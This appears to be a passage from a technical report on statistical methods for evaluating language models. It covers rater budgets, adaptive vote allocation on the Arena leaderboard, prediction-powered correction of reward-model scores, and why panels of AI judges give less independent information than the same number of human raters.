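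Another approach is to give some turns more votes than others. A model that predicted where votes would help most did better than spreading them evenly at every budget on two datasets. On the third, it did worse, significantly so at one vote per turn, because the available features barely predicted which turns needed votes. Simpler rules that sent votes to the most uncertain turns gave mixed results.

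Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that some evaluations need far more raters per item. One of their datasets was DICES, in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations for safety. The researchers simulated a model that matched the raters' answers and a worse one with some answers changed at random. They looked for the smallest budget at which they could reliably tell the two models apart, and the best number of raters per item at that budget.

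The simulation had a budget of 1,000 ratings. When it drew new raters for each conversation, the average error in the predicted share of each answer was lowest with 40 raters per conversation. When it kept the same raters across conversations, as in the real data, the error was lowest with 100 raters per conversation, which allowed only 10 conversations. Since 100 was the largest number tested, the true optimum in this second case could be higher.

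These numbers are so high partly because the goal was to compare whole distributions of answers. If 60% of people call a conversation unsafe, one random rater and one answer from a perfect model will disagree 48% of the time. That noise can hide the difference between a perfect model and a slightly worse one. With 100 raters and 100 model answers, the two shares of "unsafe" answers will typically differ by only about 6 points. For accuracy, which uses only the most common answer to each item, the best number was 40 on DICES, whether or not the simulation tracked raters, and one on a dataset of toxic comments.

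Tracking raters matters because a strict rater is strict on every item. Suppose 0.02 of the within-item variance of 0.20 comes from such differences between people. If the same K people rate every item, the variance of the average becomes

0.04/N + 0.02/K + 0.18/(NK)

With 1,000 ratings, this is lowest when 20 to 25 people each rate 40 to 50 items. If one person rated all 1,000 items, the variance would be over 80 times as high as if 1,000 people rated one item each. In DICES, differences between raters are a reason to have more raters per item. When each person can rate different items, the same differences are therefore only a reason to use more people, not to have more of them rate each item.

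Adding raters can also make results worse if the analyst has to estimate something about each one. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, ranked 45 language models using up to 18 AI judges and estimated how sensitive each judge was to differences in quality. When there were few comparisons in total, adding judges could make the ranking agree less with the full-data ranking. The researchers attribute this to each judge contributing too few comparisons. Adding judges helped when there were many comparisons.

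The evidence for harm is limited because it comes from rank correlations, while the correlations between the scores themselves improved as the researchers added judges. Each result also averages only five random selections of judges. But the same problem makes it hard to estimate the reliability of individual human raters who vote two or three times each.

### Choosing the next comparison

On a leaderboard, the budget also has to cover many pairs of models. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS proposed picking the pairs whose next vote would reduce uncertainty most. The probability of picking pair *a* is proportional to

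√(V_a/n_a) − √(V_a/(n_a + 1))

where n_a is the number of votes on the pair so far and V_a is the estimated variance for that pair. The expression is the drop in the standard error from one more vote. If V is the same for two pairs, one with 10 votes is about 30 times as likely to come up next as one with 100.

The researchers tested the rule on votes simulated from Bradley-Terry scores, which they had fitted to 213,576 real votes. To estimate pairwise win rates to a set precision, the adaptive rule needed 4,400 votes and random sampling needed 6,800. For the Bradley-Terry scores, the adaptive rule needed 16,400 votes and random sampling needed 17,200, only 5% more.

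The gain is probably smaller for scores because the rule considers each pair separately. When two models have few direct votes, their comparisons with other models may already give a precise estimate of the difference between their scores. Effective resistance would account for these indirect comparisons. A rule designed for rankings could favor votes that strengthen weak connections or separate models with nearly equal scores. HUMAINE also chose its pairings adaptively.

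Under its current, simpler policy, Arena usually gives every public model the same chance of appearing in a battle, though it may adjust these chances to protect the leaderboard or improve the site for visitors. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one. The 2024 rule does not appear in the policy.

Uniform sampling is easy to explain and treats every model's developer similarly, but it collects few votes on the closest contests among the top models. If 100 models are active and every pair is equally likely, fewer than 1% of battles are between two of the top ten. Arena could concentrate votes there and use inverse-frequency weights to keep estimating the same quantity, but the other models' scores would be noisier.

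### Confidence intervals after adaptive choices

Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the results don't affect how many ratings each item gets. Suppose every response in a collection has a true like rate of 50%. A developer gets one rating per response and pays for a second only if the first is a like. Half the responses finish with an average of 0%, a quarter with 50% and a quarter with 100%, so their mean score is 37.5% instead of 50%. The mean is too low because the second rating tends to lower the scores of responses that were liked at first, while those that were disliked never get a second rating that could raise their scores.

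Posterior means avoid this bias if the prior is right. On leaderboards, inverse-probability weights keep the estimated win rates unbiased. For its confidence intervals to be valid in large samples, LMSYS's method also requires each pair's selection probability to stay above some fixed minimum and converge as votes accumulate.

Using the results to decide when to stop can cause a similar problem. Suppose an analyst compares two equally good models, checks the 95% interval after every 100 votes, and stops as soon as it excludes a tie. Over ten checks, the analyst will declare a winner about 19% of the time instead of 5%. The gap will also look too large. To end the test at the first check, one model must win about 60 of the 100 votes, which puts it 70 rating points ahead. Using 2.56 standard errors instead of 1.96 at every check brings the error rate back to about 5%. With no limit on the number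 of checks, the analyst needs intervals that remain valid whenever the test stops, which are wider still.

Stopping once the interval is narrow enough does much less harm, because its width depends mostly on the number of votes and hardly on who wins. Arena's policy is to collect at least 1,000 votes on a model and continue "until the model's rating stabilizes," but it doesn't define stability. If Arena waits for the score to stop moving, the stopping time depends partly on the results. Any effect on the score should fade as the model receives more votes after it is listed. Arena also says it can't pause or end the testing of a public model once testing begins, which prevents a developer from stopping at a favorable moment.

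### Correcting predictions with human ratings

AI predictions can fill in for missing human ratings if the developer also measures how wrong they are. The developer predicts the rating of every item, collects human ratings on a random sample, and calculates

average prediction for all items − average of (prediction − human rating) for the human-rated items

Suppose a reward model predicts that model X would win 62% of 100,000 battles against model Y. People vote on a random 1,000 of them. On those battles, the average prediction is 63%, but X wins only 57% of the votes. The predictions are therefore about 6 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 56%.

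This method is called prediction-powered inference. It works even if the predictions are badly biased, because the human votes measure the bias. The gain in precision depends on how well the predictions track the votes from battle to battle. If single votes have a variance of 0.25 and the difference between prediction and vote has a variance of 0.19, 1,000 votes combined with predictions give about the same precision as 1,300 votes alone. More predictions can't increase the precision further, because the remaining noise comes from the human-rated sample. The sample must also resemble the other battles. If people vote mostly on short, easy prompts, the correction may be wrong for long ones.

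Poor predictions can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human votes alone. *PPI++*, a tuned version of the method, gives the predictions less weight when they are less useful. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) proposes another version, designed to need no more human data than an estimate without predictions.

### Sharing corrections across model pairs

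With only a few votes on a pair of models, the correction itself is noisy. Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing*, reduce this noise by looking at many pairs together. Their method estimates how much the predictor's bias varies across pairs, then shrinks each pair's correction. In the simplest version, where biases are normally distributed around zero with variance A, it subtracts

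A/(A + τ²) × (the pair's estimated bias)

where τ is the standard error of the estimated bias. If a pair's predictions seem 6 points too high, with a standard error of 6, and biases typically vary by 6 points, the method subtracts 3 points. If biases are small on most pairs, it relies more on the predictions. If they are large, it applies nearly the full correction.

The researchers tested the method on 298 pairs of models from Arena, with predictions from a public reward model. In each of 200 random splits, they kept 20% of the human votes and hid the rest. They used each pair's average over all the votes as the true win rate. The table shows the results for 90% intervals, which should miss the true rate 10% of the time.

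| Method | Intervals that missed | Width compared with human votes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without correction | 65% | not stated |
| Shrunken correction, normal distribution of biases | 11% | 25% shorter |
| Shrunken correction, flexible distribution of biases | 15% | 29% shorter |

The normal version's intervals were also 23% shorter than those from the tuned correction applied to each pair separately. Together, these figures imply that the separate corrections shortened the intervals by only about 3%, so most of the gain came from sharing information across pairs. Shortening an interval by 25% would otherwise take about 78% more votes.

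The flexible version's intervals missed too often. Ling and colleagues explain that the distribution of biases was hard to estimate in this dataset, and that small samples of wins and losses may not fit the method's normal approximations. The method also assumes that biases on different pairs come from the same distribution. Its guarantee applies to the average over all pairs, so the intervals may miss much more often for a pair with an unusual model, such as one whose style the reward model strongly overrates.

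### Scores before the votes arrive

On 30 July 2026, Arena (2026) introduced AutoEval, which publishes predicted scores to provide "immediate, calibrated model ratings" while human votes accumulate. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the scores come from reward models based on millions of users' preferences. For image generation, Arena trained a reward model on more than 3 million preference pairs. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist promising models before paying for a full live evaluation.

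In an independent test of how accurate such scores can be, *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) compared scores from AI judges with scores from human votes for 55 models in an Arena dataset. The judges usually put the models in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98, but exaggerated the gaps between models. When the researchers recorded each judgment as a win, loss or tie, the average error was 27 to 63 points, depending on the judge.

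Recording only the winner treats a judge's ratings of 9 against 8 the same as 8 against 2. Kargi and Salinas instead converted the rating difference d into a win probability, 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), with β chosen to match the human scale. They fitted the Bradley-Terry scores to these probabilities. The average error fell to 17.9 points, without any human votes on the model being tested. If the errors are roughly normal, that is about as accurate as 240 human votes in even matchups.

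An error of 18 points is small enough for choosing a shortlist but too large to settle the order at the top of Arena, where the two leading models were 7 points apart in November 2026. More AI judgments wouldn't necessarily reduce the error, because a judge can overrate the same model in every battle. Kargi and Salinas therefore widen their intervals using the errors they observed on other models. For each of those models, they divide the error by the judge score's standard error. For a 90% interval, they multiply the new model's standard error by a number large enough to cover about 90% of these ratios. The coverage guarantee holds on average over new models similar to the old ones, so it may not apply to a model with a very different style.

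A reward model trained on Arena votes will also tend to learn the voters' habits, and more votes from the same pool can't correct for them.

### Why 32 AI judges are not 32 people

Using many AI judges reduces the noise from any one of them but doesn't remove the errors they share. To measure how useful a large panel is, Li and colleagues had 32 language models label items from three language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the share of models choosing each label with the share of people who chose it in a dataset with many human labels per item.

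If m random people label an item, the average squared error of their shares is J/m, where J is the error with one person. Li and colleagues calculated the error, E, of a panel of 32 models, then divided J by E to get the number of people who would give the same error. On the three tasks, the panel matched the human shares about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people would. Extending the curve to an unlimited number of similar models raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

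The limit has the same cause as the limit on repeated votes by one person. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging 32 judges reduces the variance only as much as averaging about 3.1 independent judges would (32/(1 + 31 × 0.3)), and an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to about 3.3. Any bias that all the judges share adds to the error, and averaging doesn't reduce it. The figures from these language tasks may not apply to chatbot preferences, where the judges' errors and the amount of human disagreement could be very different.

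Choosing less similar judges helped more than adding similar ones. For panels of five or seven, Li and colleagues started with the most accurate individual judges, then replaced at most two from the top six with judges ranked 15th or lower for accuracy. Yet in all eight tests, including on a separate dataset of toxic comments, the new panels' majority votes were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and their label shares were closer to the human ones.
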